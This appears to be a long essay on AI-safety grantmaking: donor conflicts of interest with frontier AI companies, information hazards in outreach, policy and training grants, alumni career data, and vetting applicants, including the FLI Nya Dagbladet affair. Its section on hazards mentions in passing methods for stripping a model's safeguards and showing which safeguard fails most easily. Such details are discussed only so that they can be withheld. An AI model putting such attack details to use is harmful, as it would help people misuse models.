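Donors had hoped that people who took the risks seriously would make these companies safer from within. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged such people to quit. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also left and called the company's culture broken. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026).

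In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, November 2026). The complaint was that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

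The number of signatures is weak evidence of whether the early investment was a mistake, because the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to go faster, and they can't all have had the same objection. The dropped commitments are better evidence. A donor who backed Anthropic because they expected it to stop when necessary would have to ask what still makes that likely.

Employees at both companies have raised similar worries. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many staff no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. The companies still make the decision, and donors with little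 or no formal control can't hold them to these answers.

People who defend working with the companies can point to the access that METR's staff now have at Anthropic. They can also argue that if the most worried employees follow Bengio's advice, less worried people will take their jobs. This applies Tallinn's replaceability argument to labour and has the same gap. Others could do the job of a respected safety researcher who joins a company, but a less respected replacement would reassure outsiders less.

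Donations from Anthropic's founders and employees may soon fund a good deal of grantmaking, including screening. The company's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which came to about $37.8 billion at Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. Other employees have pledged shares too, and Anthropic has promised to match some donations. The founders' pledges aren't legally binding, not all of the money will go to AI safety, and much of it will be unavailable until the owners can sell their shares. But 0.5% of $37.8 billion is $189 million, which would pay for more than 900 years of an evaluator's work at $200,000 a year.

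Critics expect donors who hold Anthropic shares to favour technical research that AI companies are comfortable with and to neglect campaigns for a pause or strict regulation. Selling the shares before giving would remove the donors' financial interest in Anthropic's success, but someone who has spent years building the company would naturally still believe that having a careful developer at the frontier is better than having none. An evaluator hired by such a donor might learn which recommendations the donor readily accepts, even without being told to go easy on Anthropic.

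### When the evaluator has ties to the company

Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It also said it had relied largely on its technical advisers' views in deciding that OpenAI and DeepMind were the leading candidates for this kind of partnership, but it didn't say which advisers it had consulted. Although the disclosure was unusually candid, readers couldn't tell how much of the favourable judgement came from OpenAI employees.

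Ties like these can bias even an honest evaluator. She has seen her friends' good intentions herself but has only read the critics' objections. She can quickly get an answer from someone at the company, and it will usually sound reasonable. If the grant goes badly, she will have to criticise people she sees socially. But the ties also give her better information than a stranger has, and Open Philanthropy counted its existing relationships with OpenAI staff as an advantage.

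Disclosing a financial interest lets readers discount a judgement, but they can't tell by how much without knowing the size of the interest. Karnofsky once wrote about AI companies on the assumption that readers knew his wife had a significant stake in Anthropic. He later disclosed it explicitly, along with her shares in OpenAI, which he said he should have mentioned before. He declined to give the amounts and thought readers didn't need them. That level of disclosure may be enough for a public essay. But a colleague deciding whether Karnofsky should assess a grant that affects Anthropic would want to know at least the rough size of the stake, because one worth a fortune would create very different pressures from one worth a month's salary.

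He has also complained that people infer his opinions from his marriage. They shouldn't, since couples disagree and a conflict of interest doesn't show that a judgement is wrong. The conflict is still a reason to have someone else check the judgement, preferably someone with no friends at the organisation being judged and no savings invested in it.

Recusal, where the conflicted person takes no part in the decision, does more than disclosure but is easy to do badly. If an evaluator gives up her vote after writing the memo, she has already chosen the evidence that everyone else will read. She can still answer factual questions, but a colleague should write the recommendation and record her answers. Advisers' conflicts matter as much as those of staff. Some former employees of AI companies have signed agreements not to criticise their old employer, so a funder should ask about these agreements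 before treating a lack of criticism as reassurance.

Recusal can also lose a funder the influence it paid for. Karnofsky resolved his conflict by resigning from OpenAI's board, but Open Philanthropy's published terms hadn't mentioned a right to name a successor. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy resigned from Anthropic's board because of a conflict with his employer's policy advocacy. One critic thought it would be a worrying sign about Anthropic if a director couldn't also argue for strong regulation. Whether or not the critic is right, Anthropic's board lost a safety-minded director because his other work was also about safety. A funder planning to put its own staff on a company's board should expect the same problem.

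### Four tests for a company-linked applicant

Suppose a startup sells software that monitors AI agents for dangerous behaviour. It asks a philanthropic fund for $3 million in exchange for shares, and its first customer would be a frontier AI company.

The evaluator should start with replaceability, which can settle the matter quickly, by asking to see offers from other investors. If a venture capital firm has already offered $3 million on similar terms, the fund's money neither speeds up AI much nor does much good, and the decision depends on whatever else the fund would bring. If nobody else will invest, she needs to know whether other investors doubt the product or just see too little profit in safety. As in the RLHF dispute, the answer affects the benefit as well as the harm.

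Next, the funder should work out what control the fund would gain and whether it would hold up in a dispute. A board seat achieves little if it carries one vote in seven and the founders control the rest. More useful rights might include reading the startup's contracts with AI companies, vetoing a sale to one of them, and naming a new director if the first has to leave. The funder should picture the worst plausible dispute and ask what the founders could do if they ignored the fund. If they could resign, take the engineers with them and start again within a month, these rights would give the fund little control.

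Endorsement is harder to limit. When Open Philanthropy supported OpenAI, and when Tallinn and Moskovitz backed Anthropic, their reputations may have helped the companies recruit, whether or not they intended it. One critic suggested that Tallinn publish his concerns about a company before investing, so that prospective employees could read them. The fund could do that here and keep its name out of the startup's job advertisements. If the founders would refuse the $3 million on those terms, they probably want the fund's endorsement more than the money.

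The last test is what incentives an organisation will have after it grows. OpenAI was a nonprofit when it received the grant, and the published terms didn't cover what would happen if it took on investors. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) reports that after OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit held shares in the company worth about $130 billion and was due to receive more once the company reached a certain valuation. The shares give the nonprofit far more to spend than its donors ever gave it, but they also create its conflict of interest over acceleration.

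The startup will probably face this problem with its first customer. Once a single AI company provides most of the revenue, the founders will find it hard to report that the company's agents are dangerous, or to refuse when it asks for the monitoring data to train better agents. The fund can ask for the customer contract to limit that use of the data, and can release the second half of the money only after checking that the contract includes those limits. It should set these terms before it invests, while the founders still need the $3 million.

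## Judging outreach, policy work and training programmes

Video series about AI risk, campaigns for regulation and summer schools for young researchers work by changing what people think about and where they take jobs, and they can do harm the same way. They have no customer contract for a funder to limit and no scoring code to keep private. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Bergal (2026) gives as examples of harm misrepresenting important ideas to a large audience, alienating people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, and empowering individuals who end up making the field worse. She thinks the good has substantially outweighed the harm, but she works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds much of this work and gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

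Her list leaves out acceleration, which several readers raised in the comments. Outreach can persuade people that AI is worth building, and a training programme can supply AI companies with staff.

### How true information does harm

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, explained in *Information Hazards* (2011) how spreading true information can do harm. The danger can lie in specific data, such as a blueprint, or in a general idea without any details. For an AI grant, a working method for stripping a model's safeguards would be a data hazard, while the news alone that somebody had done it cheaply would be an idea hazard.

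Bostrom argues that attention hazards arise because anyone who wants to do damage has to search through a huge number of possible methods, most of them poor. When experts publicly concentrate on defending against one method, they show an attacker where to look. The better they are at identifying the worst weakness, the more they help the attacker. He adds that clumsy secrecy can also backfire, because someone who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

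AI safety funders worry that outreach could do harm even if nobody is malicious. Someone might hear that AI could become powerful enough to endanger everyone, believe it, and decide to build it, perhaps because they would rather do it themselves than leave it to someone less careful.

### DeepMind and OpenAI

DeepMind's history fits this account only partly. Shane Legg, one of its three founders, called AI his number one risk for the century. He and Demis Hassabis met their first big investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Institute, a small charity that warned about AI. Jaan Tallinn, who took the same warnings seriously, invested too. But Legg and Hassabis had wanted to build general AI for years before they founded the company in 2010. People who worried about AI helped them more with introductions and money than with the idea.

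OpenAI is a better example. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Three months later he told Elon Musk in an email that people almost certainly couldn't stop AI from being developed, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They and others announced OpenAI that December. In 2023 Altman credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, with doing more than anyone else to accelerate general AI. Yudkowsky was by then a fierce critic of companies like OpenAI, so the remark may have been partly a jab.

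Nobody knows how much sooner powerful AI arrived because of the warnings. Google, Facebook and Baidu were all recruiting deep-learning researchers by 2013, and they had commercial reasons to. The warnings may have had more effect on which companies lead than on when powerful AI arrived.

A commenter on Bergal's post argued that if the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic counts as a result of efforts to build the field, those efforts have probably been strongly net-negative so far. Oliver Habryka found this plausible but not obvious. He thought anyone who blames the movement for the companies must also credit it with a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons, which makes it one of the few groups people now turn to for advice. Bergal agreed. She doubted that slower AI development would have gained much useful time, and expected that the world would have faced the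 same risks with less understanding.

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the training programme MATS, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (2026) that the safety field was so small before ChatGPT that delaying the boom by a year or two would have produced little extra research. He added that the field has since grown because of the publicity. This weakens the case that early acceleration was harmful, though less so for someone who thinks the extra time would have been used for regulation.

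### What is still hazardous in 2026

Bergal also argued that new projects will accelerate AI much less than old ones may have done, because so much interest and money now comes from people who are not concerned about catastrophic risk. This argument is convincing for general publicity. Investors already know that AI is valuable, so an evaluator can mostly ignore the worry that a charity's film will make AI sound exciting.

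Although AI is now famous, attackers still have to search for ways to misuse it. A campaign video can save them some of that work by showing which safeguard fails most easily, and so can a policy report that ranks the ways a criminal could misuse a model. Applicants include such material because concrete examples persuade people. An evaluator can ask them to describe the kind of failure publicly and give the details only to the company or government body that can fix it. She should also keep those details out of her own published reasons for the decision. It is usually better to leave a passage out than to redact it, because visible redactions attract interest.

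Governments may also respond to a warning about AI by racing to develop it. Officials already know that AI matters, but a briefing on how decisive it could be in war might convince a defence ministry that it is falling behind. A talk to machine-learning students carries a similar risk if it singles out one neglected training method as the most frightening, because some students will want to try it. In both cases, the makeup of the audience matters more than its size.

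Funders can also be too cautious about outreach. The team behind the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) was the first to fund Robert Miles's explanatory videos on AI safety, when other funders doubted the value of public communication. According to ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, Miles has reached hundreds of thousands of new people with accurate messages, and the team considers the grant one of its better ones. The team is judging its own grant, but it funded the videos partly to test whether they could work, and a small grant to one careful presenter is a cheap way to do that.

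### The dispute over policy grants

In 2022 a critic with two years' experience of policy work complained that the Long-Term Future Fund was rejecting policy projects out of an exaggerated fear of accidental harm. Bergal, who then chaired the fund, accepted much of this description. She said the fund regularly paid for policy research but set a much higher bar for projects that dealt directly with policymakers. She could think of only three grants for such projects in the previous year.

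She gave four reasons for the higher bar. A project might push a harmful policy or make an important issue partisan. It might leave officials thinking that people who worry about the long-term future are unrealistic or incompetent. Or it might establish itself in an area first, so that better people who came later would feel they had to work through it.

Another person who had dealt with several funders answered each point. He argued that lobbyists, agencies and the press fight over every proposal, which makes it hard for anyone to get a bad one adopted. Incompetent advocates don't get far enough to do damage, he said, and officials already hear from so many people that one more group takes little of their attention. He also pointed to Carrick Flynn, who had just lost a Democratic primary for Congress with backing from effective altruist donors, and said the campaign hadn't turned concern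 for the long-term future into a partisan issue.

Bergal conceded that most grants were very unlikely to lead to harmful laws or partisanship, since a group has to be unusually successful to cause either. She remained concerned about the other two risks. People who want meetings with policymakers often get them, and they leave an impression whether or not their policy advances. She had also seen newcomers avoid an area because somebody else seemed to have claimed it.

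The fund favoured applicants with policy experience, although Bergal thought the 20 years mentioned by the critic was too high a bar. The critic feared that this attitude was driving away anyone who might go on to do direct policy work. Both concerns are reasonable. A clumsy first meeting can make a minister unwilling to engage for years, but if funders back only experienced people, there will be nobody to send when officials are willing to listen. Funders could address both concerns by paying newcomers to work under someone who already knows the officials.

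The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Bergal said the rejected projects she remembered hadn't promised much benefit either, because their policy proposals weren't very good. The critic thought British AI policy work had only a minimal chance of reducing the risk from AI, and none of the rejected applications he knew of were about AI. The dispute is therefore better evidence about how funders handle downside risk than about whether they turned away good AI policy projects.

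The critic had also heard that outside experts could in effect veto a grant. Bergal replied that the fund rarely asked more than one or two experts, but that it probably didn't fund a policy project if the expert was negative about it. She had noticed that policy experts disagreed a surprising amount about which projects were good. Suppose that any objection blocks a grant, and that each expert independently objects to 30% of good proposals (the figure is invented). Two experts would then block 51% of good proposals, and four would block 76%. An evaluator who consults more experts to be careful will therefore reject more good projects, unless she weighs their reasons instead of treating each objection as a veto.

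ARM Fund averages scores instead. Each manager who reads an application can rate it from −5 to +5, and it passes if the average exceeds a threshold of roughly 2.5 to 3. An application with a single −5 would fail if two other managers rated it +5, but pass if five did. Averaging protects unusual projects from one pessimist, but a manager who alone has noticed a serious danger has to persuade the others.

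Campaigners have since claimed that events proved the cautious side wrong. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, wrote that people had warned his group, ControlAI, about downside risks and told it to stick to current issues. In little more than a year it briefed over 150 British lawmakers on extinction risk and superintelligence, and 112 supported its campaign for binding regulation. Most of them weren't put off. But a politician risks little by signing a statement, and ControlAI's figures won't show whether any lawmakers now refuse to meet the next group.

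*Best practices already exist* (2026) reports that 39 members of the US Congress, 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats, had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control by mid-2026, so the subject was not confined to one party. The post also says this count doubled about every five and a half months. That rate can't hold for the whole period the post covers, because a count of five in early 2023 would have exceeded the total membership of Congress by mid-2026.

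Funders also rarely estimate the harm of leaving policy work unfunded. If no applicant gets an official's attention, someone else will, and that person may want the opposite policy. Bergal thought it would take too long to do a full risk analysis of every application, and that funders should save it for those with the most to gain. By that reasoning, an ambitious policy project deserves more investigation than a modest one, even if it looks riskier at first.

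### Where trainees go

Bergal's case for training is that someone who brings an equally talented friend into the field for a whole career has nearly doubled their own lifetime contribution. By the same reasoning, if the friend ends up making AI more capable, that effect also counts as part of the recruiter's impact.

MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors in Berkeley and London, publishes more about its alumni than most programmes do. It had 446 alumni by January 2026.

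| Source of the figure | People covered | Working on safety | Working on capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 alumni | 78%, many of them independently | 1.4% |
| MATS recruitment notice, 2025 | alumni from before 2025 | 80%, including security | not given |
| Outside check of alumni profiles | about 650 alumni of nine fellowships | a share very similar to MATS's own figure | 4.5% at frontier companies, outside their safety teams |
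| MATS comment on Bergal's post, 2026 | MATS alumni | eight for every one in capabilities | one for every eight in safety |

The 1.4% in the 2024 survey was one person. MATS later listed two more alumni with capabilities jobs who had answered too late to be counted, and adding just those two would have raised the share to about 4%. The 2026 ratio of eight alumni in safety to one in capabilities is much less favourable than the survey result. If about 80% of the 446 alumni work on safety, the ratio implies that about 45 work on capabilities, or five or six per cohort. In 2023 MATS thought it very unlikely that a cohort would produce even one to five, though cohorts have grown since.

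None of these figures gives the share of MATS alumni at frontier companies by role. The recruitment notice counts more than 200 people at a list of employers that includes both frontier companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) and the British government's AI Security Institute and METR. A later MATS survey has separate columns for safety organisations and frontier companies, but they add up to well over 100% in every cohort, which means many people must be counted in both. MATS also warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond. The outside check comes closest to giving the breakdown by role, but its author worked quickly and judged by eye who was doing safety work.

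### Harm or success?

A safety researcher at Anthropic counts as a success in most of these figures, but Habryka would hesitate to call that a success. He thinks some field-building programmes are predictably very good and others predictably very bad. His rough test is whether a programme sends people to places where incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, or to places where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. By that test, any job at a frontier company is suspect, including a safety role.

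Another commenter on Bergal's post worried that some safety work makes today's models reliable enough to sell but doesn't solve the problem for much more capable ones. On that view, part of the 80% should be counted in the other column. The commenter no longer holds the most extreme version, in which such work is mainly harmful, but knows people who do.

Kidd doesn't think anyone can cleanly separate safety work from capabilities work. On The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he said that all safety work is capabilities work, giving the example of RLHF, which made models both easier to steer and more worth buying. He called the race between AI companies reckless, but he expects market pressure to produce advanced AI whatever safety researchers do. He therefore hopes for safer products, strict regulation and, ideally, a slow introduction that countries agree on. He said that much interpretability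 research can use freely available models, while research on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one needs more advanced systems.

People who count these jobs as a success can also argue that one safety researcher is worth several capabilities researchers, because the safety field is much smaller. MATS put the figure at five to ten in 2023. The 2026 comment raised it to about 100, while allowing that 10 wasn't crazy. At eight safety jobs for each capabilities job, MATS would do more good than harm even if each safety researcher did only as much good as a capabilities researcher did harm. But these figures are medians. OpenAI had only a handful of founders, and one alumnus who starts a similar company could do more harm than several cohorts do good.

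The comparison also leaves out what the trainees would have done without the programme, so two programmes with identical employment figures can have different effects. Suppose that of 100 graduates, 72 work on safety, 9 on capabilities and 19 on something else. If 50 would have worked on safety anyway and 15 on capabilities, the programme added 22 people to safety and removed 6 from capabilities. If 60 would have worked on safety anyway and only 2 on capabilities, it added 12 to safety and 7 to capabilities.

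MATS argued in 2023 that most of its trainees would have gone into AI anyway, since the typical trainee was a postgraduate in a technical subject and only 10% were undergraduates. It also paid much less than an industry internship, to deter people who mainly wanted a career in AI. By January 2026, according to Kidd, about 20% of trainees had no bachelor's degree. Younger people have made fewer commitments, so a programme probably changes their careers more, for better or worse.

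Training can also keep people away from capabilities work. In 2019 an evaluator at the Long-Term Future Fund recommended paying someone to study AI safety before starting a doctorate in machine learning, partly because the usual academic route could lead them straight into making AI more capable.

How training programmes select participants matters too. In 2023 MATS said that it designed its recruitment to attract people who wanted to reduce catastrophic risk. For its summer 2026 cohort, about 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places. MATS ranked applicants for empirical research by a composite score that gave 50% weight to research skills, 35% to technical execution and 15% to soft skills. Recruiters at a frontier AI company would look for much the same qualities. Applicants had described their motivation at an earlier stage, and mentors could consider it later, but it was not a separate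 part of the score.

Many people in the field credit such programmes with influencing their careers. When Coefficient surveyed several hundred of them in 2023, 60% named something its team had funded among their four biggest influences. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites the survey as evidence that the field would otherwise have grown much less. Coefficient funds 80,000 Hours, which a fifth of respondents named. The survey covered only people who were in the field or likely to join it, so it can't show how many others attended the same events and went on to build AI.

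A better comparison would be between the last applicants admitted and the first ones left out, two years later. MATS could do this because its mentors already rank applicants and keep a waiting list. With perhaps a few dozen people in each group, only a large difference would be detectable.

Time limits the benefit of training programmes. One of Bergal's commenters guessed that half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. Someone replied that such programmes attract very able people, who will be using the models to improve themselves anyway. On the separate question of whether short timelines favour direct work over training, Bergal said she had seen many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that delay has already done harm.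 An influential memo in 2022 argued against building a mass movement because it would dilute the field's quality, and frontier companies then grew two- or threefold a year. Their growth shows that they kept hiring regardless of whether the safety field grew, though it doesn't show that the memo was wrong about quality.

### What to ask each applicant

A video maker or writer should be able to say who their audience is and what they hope it will do. The evaluator can ask for a trial showing to 20 strangers and read what the strangers write afterwards. If several of them want to work at an AI company after seeing it, the script needs changing. The evaluator should also have someone who understands misuse read the script before release, and ask the applicant which example they would cut if that reader objected.

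For policy work, the evaluator needs the name of the office, the decision it is about to make and the exact request. She should ask who else is talking to that office and whether the applicant has spoken to them. She should also ask who will attend the meeting and whether any of them has done this before. If an outside expert objects, she needs the reason, because inexperience can be remedied but a threat to a confidential negotiation may not be. She should ask who would get the meeting if this applicant didn't.

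A training programme should provide a list of all its alumni, including those who ignored its surveys, with each person's employer, team and role. In the check of nine fellowships, about a fifth of the alumni had attended more than one, so two programmes may be claiming credit for the same person's career. The evaluator should ask what trainees had planned to do before they applied, and at what stage of selection the programme considers their reasons for applying. She can also ask what staff would say to a trainee who had just been offered a job training new models at a frontier company.

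## Checking people and the risk to the field's reputation

An evaluator also has to check the people behind an application, because most of her questions are useful only if the applicant answers truthfully and can do what the plan says. A training programme can misdescribe its selection process, and a policy group can exaggerate how well it knows an official.

### References, past grants and outside advice

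Applicants choose referees who like them. The referees for the two researchers who want $140,000 will probably call them clever and hard-working, which the evaluator could have guessed from their papers. She learns more by asking each referee who else worked on the project and phoning someone the pair didn't name, such as a former manager or a co-author who left halfway through. Factual questions work best, because people who don't like criticising a colleague will often still say what he promised, what he delivered and when he admitted he was running late. She should ask the applicant before contacting a current employer, who may not know the applicant wants to leave.

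Past grants are easier to check. Among the rejections Linch described from the Long-Term Future Fund, mediocre results from an earlier grant were perhaps the most common reason. One applicant sounded smart and had a promising proposal, but had produced nothing from a previous research grant, not even a negative result, and hadn't explained why. The missing explanation is more worrying than the missing results, because research often fails and people sometimes have private reasons for not finishing, such as a death in the family. One commenter thought that someone who fails once with a small grant should get another try from a different funder, as they would in any other profession. That seems right when an experiment failed, but less so when the grantee stopped reporting.

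If nobody at the fund knows the applicant's field, the evaluator needs a specialist. One academic wanted to re-examine AI safety from the perspective of a discipline that AI safety researchers had largely ignored. Linch found an acquaintance in that general area whom his colleagues could vouch for. The acquaintance said the applicant's published work lacked rigour by the area's usual standards, but didn't know the applicant's subfield, so this was fairly weak evidence for turning down an unusual perspective. Still, an outsider working alone can easily do worse. In Linch's hypothetical example, an applicant has several papers in top journals, but people in the field all know that those journals are easy to get into and that the best work appears elsewhere.

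Specialists can also catch exaggeration. Linch treats the academic's presentation of a common line of research as new as a problem of character, not competence. This is a little harsh, since plenty of researchers honestly overrate their originality. The judgment makes more sense when the applicant knows that the reader can't tell whether the work is new.

### Dishonesty, rumours and a false alarm

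One project seemed fine from the application, but another funder had already turned it down. When Linch asked why, that funder described serious problems with the project lead's professional competence. The project was in a sensitive field, where an incompetent grantee can do harm as well as waste money.

In another case, a fund manager heard rumours about an applicant. Linch investigated and found enough to decide against recommending the grant. As examples of such findings, he lists credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data, harm to people at work and broken contracts. ARM Fund also tries to avoid people who might commit academic fraud or make honest discussion harder for others.

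An evaluator can check some of these offences directly, by comparing two texts, asking for the raw data, or reading the contract and seeing whether the work arrived. The evidence of harm to colleagues is usually what people say, so she needs to speak to someone who was there and find out whether the people repeating the story all heard it from the same person. The applicant should get a chance to answer, unless that would expose whoever complained.

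Linch also describes a case where he was wrong. A few things in an applicant's history bothered him, so he started looking into them. He learned that another grantmaker had already funded the project, apparently without the same checks. He followed up later and was reasonably sure that none of his worries had come true. He presents this as an example of caution whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

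This is only one case, and evaluators rarely see one like it, because a rejected project usually produces no results to compare with their concerns. Linch found out only because someone else was less careful. Evaluators who write down exactly what they expect to go wrong can at least check their predictions when another funder pays for a project they rejected.

Austin Chen of Manifund worries more about the good projects that a careful funder misses. He says Manifold, the prediction market he helped start, looked pretty sketchy when it first applied for money, and two funders turned it down before it did well. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, replied that a charitable funder, unlike a startup investor, might end up paying for outreach by someone combative and unconvincing, or for work by someone who handles dangerous information badly. Both kinds of applicant exist, and references help to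 tell them apart. A sketchy-looking founder is a much better candidate if former colleagues would happily work with him again than if they won't return the funder's call.

### How one grantee damages others

The quickest way for a reporter to explain an obscure organisation is to name its donors and the movement it belongs to, so groups that had nothing to do with a project end up in the story. Refusing to fund the project doesn't necessarily keep a group out of the story. In a 2024 forum discussion, *An update from Good Ventures*, someone pointed out that news articles describe Lighthaven, a conference venue, as part of effective altruism whether or not the movement's largest funder supports it.

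Officials may react without telling anyone. A minister's adviser who is about to meet a safety group might search for its name and its funder's, find a story about fraud or extremism, and cancel with the excuse that the minister's diary is full. The group would probably never learn the real reason, and unlike a group that makes a bad impression in the meeting itself, it would have done nothing wrong.

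Faked research could do the most lasting damage, because safety organisations often ask people to believe things that outsiders can't check, as with METR's redacted report on Anthropic. If any evaluation organisation turned out to have invented a result, every AI company could use that to dismiss the next alarming result. So a funder should check an applicant's data more carefully if they test models than if they write theory, because readers can follow a theoretical argument for themselves.

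### The letter to Nya Dagbladet

In August 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI and nuclear war, said in a letter that it intended to give $100,000 to a Swedish foundation. The foundation belonged to the people who ran Nya Dagbladet, a far-right online newspaper. FLI's president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, signed the letter. FLI changed its mind in November and never paid. Expo, a Swedish anti-racist organisation that investigates extremism, reported on the letter in January 2023.

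The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) describes a seven-step process. FLI receives a proposal, vets it, decides that it intends to make the grant, tells the applicant, does further due diligence, sends a binding contract and pays. FLI often tells applicants of its intention in an informal email, but this applicant, a foundation, asked for a letter. Its proposal passed the vetting but failed the due diligence three months later.

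When vetting Nya Dagbladet, FLI classed it as a right-of-centre paper that was critical of the establishment. FLI liked that it was one of the few papers in Sweden to oppose stationing nuclear weapons there. FLI found out only later that the paper endorsed "ethnopluralism", the doctrine that ethnic groups should live in separate territories.

FLI gave two reasons for missing this. The first was that the paper played down its extremism, so its history wasn't evident from its website or the proposal. The second was that people now use labels like "extremist" so carelessly that many such accusations are doubtful. The first reason is weak. Expo quotes an editorial from January 2020 in which the editor-in-chief marked Holocaust Remembrance Day by disputing that six million Jews were killed. He had also held a leading position in a far-right party. Someone who read Swedish and spent an afternoon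 on the paper's articles would probably have found enough to stop the grant. The second reason explains how a decent person could ignore a warning, but doubt about an accusation is a reason to read what the accused has written.

FLI's late check worked, though many other funders' late checks wouldn't have. At ARM Fund, for example, the final review covers matters outside the main evaluators' expertise, particularly charity law, and almost every approved grant passes. But by the time FLI's check worked, the foundation had been using FLI's name for weeks. The county authority handling its registration had doubted that it could run on about $9,500, so in September the editor told the authority about the $100,000. The authority refused to count money that hadn't been granted yet. The letter did very little for the foundation, but it was now in the public records, where Expo found it.

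FLI then handled the questions badly. When Expo wrote in December, Tegmark answered that FLI had not approved grants to anyone in Scandinavia. This was true under FLI's own seven-step process, in which a letter of intent comes before approval, but the distinction was unlikely to satisfy a journalist who had a signed letter. Tegmark stopped replying once Expo had shown him the letter. His mother had died on the day Expo first wrote, FLI's treasurer was on maternity leave and its secretary was abroad, and a law firm eventually answered for them. An organisation that makes grants needs a second person who knows enough to answer such questions, in this case by explaining that FLI had made a mistake in August and corrected it in November.

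In his first public statement, Tegmark complained about Expo's headline and pointed out that the Swedish state had given Nya Dagbladet $30,000 in 2021. According to Expo, the press authority had turned the paper down the year before, and the paper had responded by publishing the names and pictures of officials there, some of whom felt threatened. Whatever the authority's reasons for changing its decision, another funder's approval was a poor substitute for reading the paper. On 16 January Tegmark added that FLI regretted not understanding the group sooner, and two days later FLI conceded in its full statement that its vetting had been insufficient.

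Tegmark's brother, a journalist, had written for Nya Dagbladet. FLI says that the paper never paid him and that the proposal requested no money for him. Expo found no other link between Tegmark and the paper and couldn't establish whether this one had mattered. Even without money involved, a paper that publishes your brother seems more familiar than one you have never heard of. Tegmark was one of three people on the grants team, and somebody else should have handled the proposal.

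FLI promised to collect and assess more information about unfamiliar organisations, their staff and their history before a proposal moves on, and to use outside reviewers in some cases. This is the right stage for the check, because no one has signed a letter yet. FLI didn't mention family ties in the changes it announced.

The story spread to people who had no part in the decision. VICE World News opened its report with Elon Musk's donations to FLI, named cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin as another large donor, and asked both for comment. Tegmark said Musk played no role in FLI's grants. It is hard to tell how long the damage lasted. Two months later, FLI published an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI models, and it attracted tens of thousands of signatures and worldwide coverage. Nobody knows whether more people would have signed without the Nya Dagbladet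 affair, but it evidently didn't stop people listening to FLI.

### The case against screening for reputation

A funder who reads about Nya Dagbladet may decide to avoid anything that could look bad. Oliver Habryka thinks Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, did roughly that. In the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), he said that Dustin Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this restricted what Open Philanthropy could recommend. By his account, a good project's reputational risk had to be obviously small, not just small, because staff didn't get enough time with Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, to argue for exceptions. Open Philanthropy declined to appear but sent a written response, and the hosts acknowledge that the episode is one-sided.

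Even if Habryka is wrong about the motive, he may be right about the effect. If staff have five minutes with a donor, a project that takes an hour to explain will lose out, even if a full explanation would show that it is safe. Nya Dagbladet benefited from quick judgments because at a glance it looked like a small newspaper opposed to nuclear weapons.

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving, but it didn't name them. It said it had expanded too fast and its leaders lacked the time and energy to engage with so many strategies. It also said the decision didn't reflect the value of the grantees' work, and that it was very likely giving up significant opportunities to do good. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, gave research on whether digital minds could matter morally as one example of work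 that Good Ventures wouldn't fund.

Habryka objected in the forum discussion that this was closer to a blacklist than a shorter list of priorities. Good Ventures still supported AI safety work, but apparently would no longer fund his AI safety nonprofit, Lightcone Infrastructure. He thought funders should judge people by their reasoning and results, not by their conclusions or associates. He said people were studying digital minds because they thought what they learned would affect how to make AI go well. He also thought such odd, neglected questions had attracted other large donors, including Jaan Tallinn and Buterin, and that dropping those questions would cost the field money later.

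Habryka had lost funding himself, so he wasn't neutral. But Moskovitz accepted part of his description and said a broad approach had been necessary. Moskovitz had first tried to deal with problem grants one at a time, but found that impressions at the time of the grant didn't predict later trouble well enough.

If that is right, there is less reason to hope that better references will prevent trouble. Moskovitz, though, wanted to predict which grantees would later do or host something he couldn't stand behind. No referee, even a former colleague who can say whether the applicant faked data, can predict whom the applicant will invite to a conference in two years.

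Moskovitz also rejected "PR risk" as too narrow a description. His energy, attention, capacity for stress and political influence were scarcer than his money, and every area used some of them up. One example he gave was his anxiety about retribution for his political work. In a later comment, he wrote that others had framed the debate as being about reputation, while he cared about where his responsibility lay. He no longer wanted to discover that he had "paid for the platform" given to someone he loathed.

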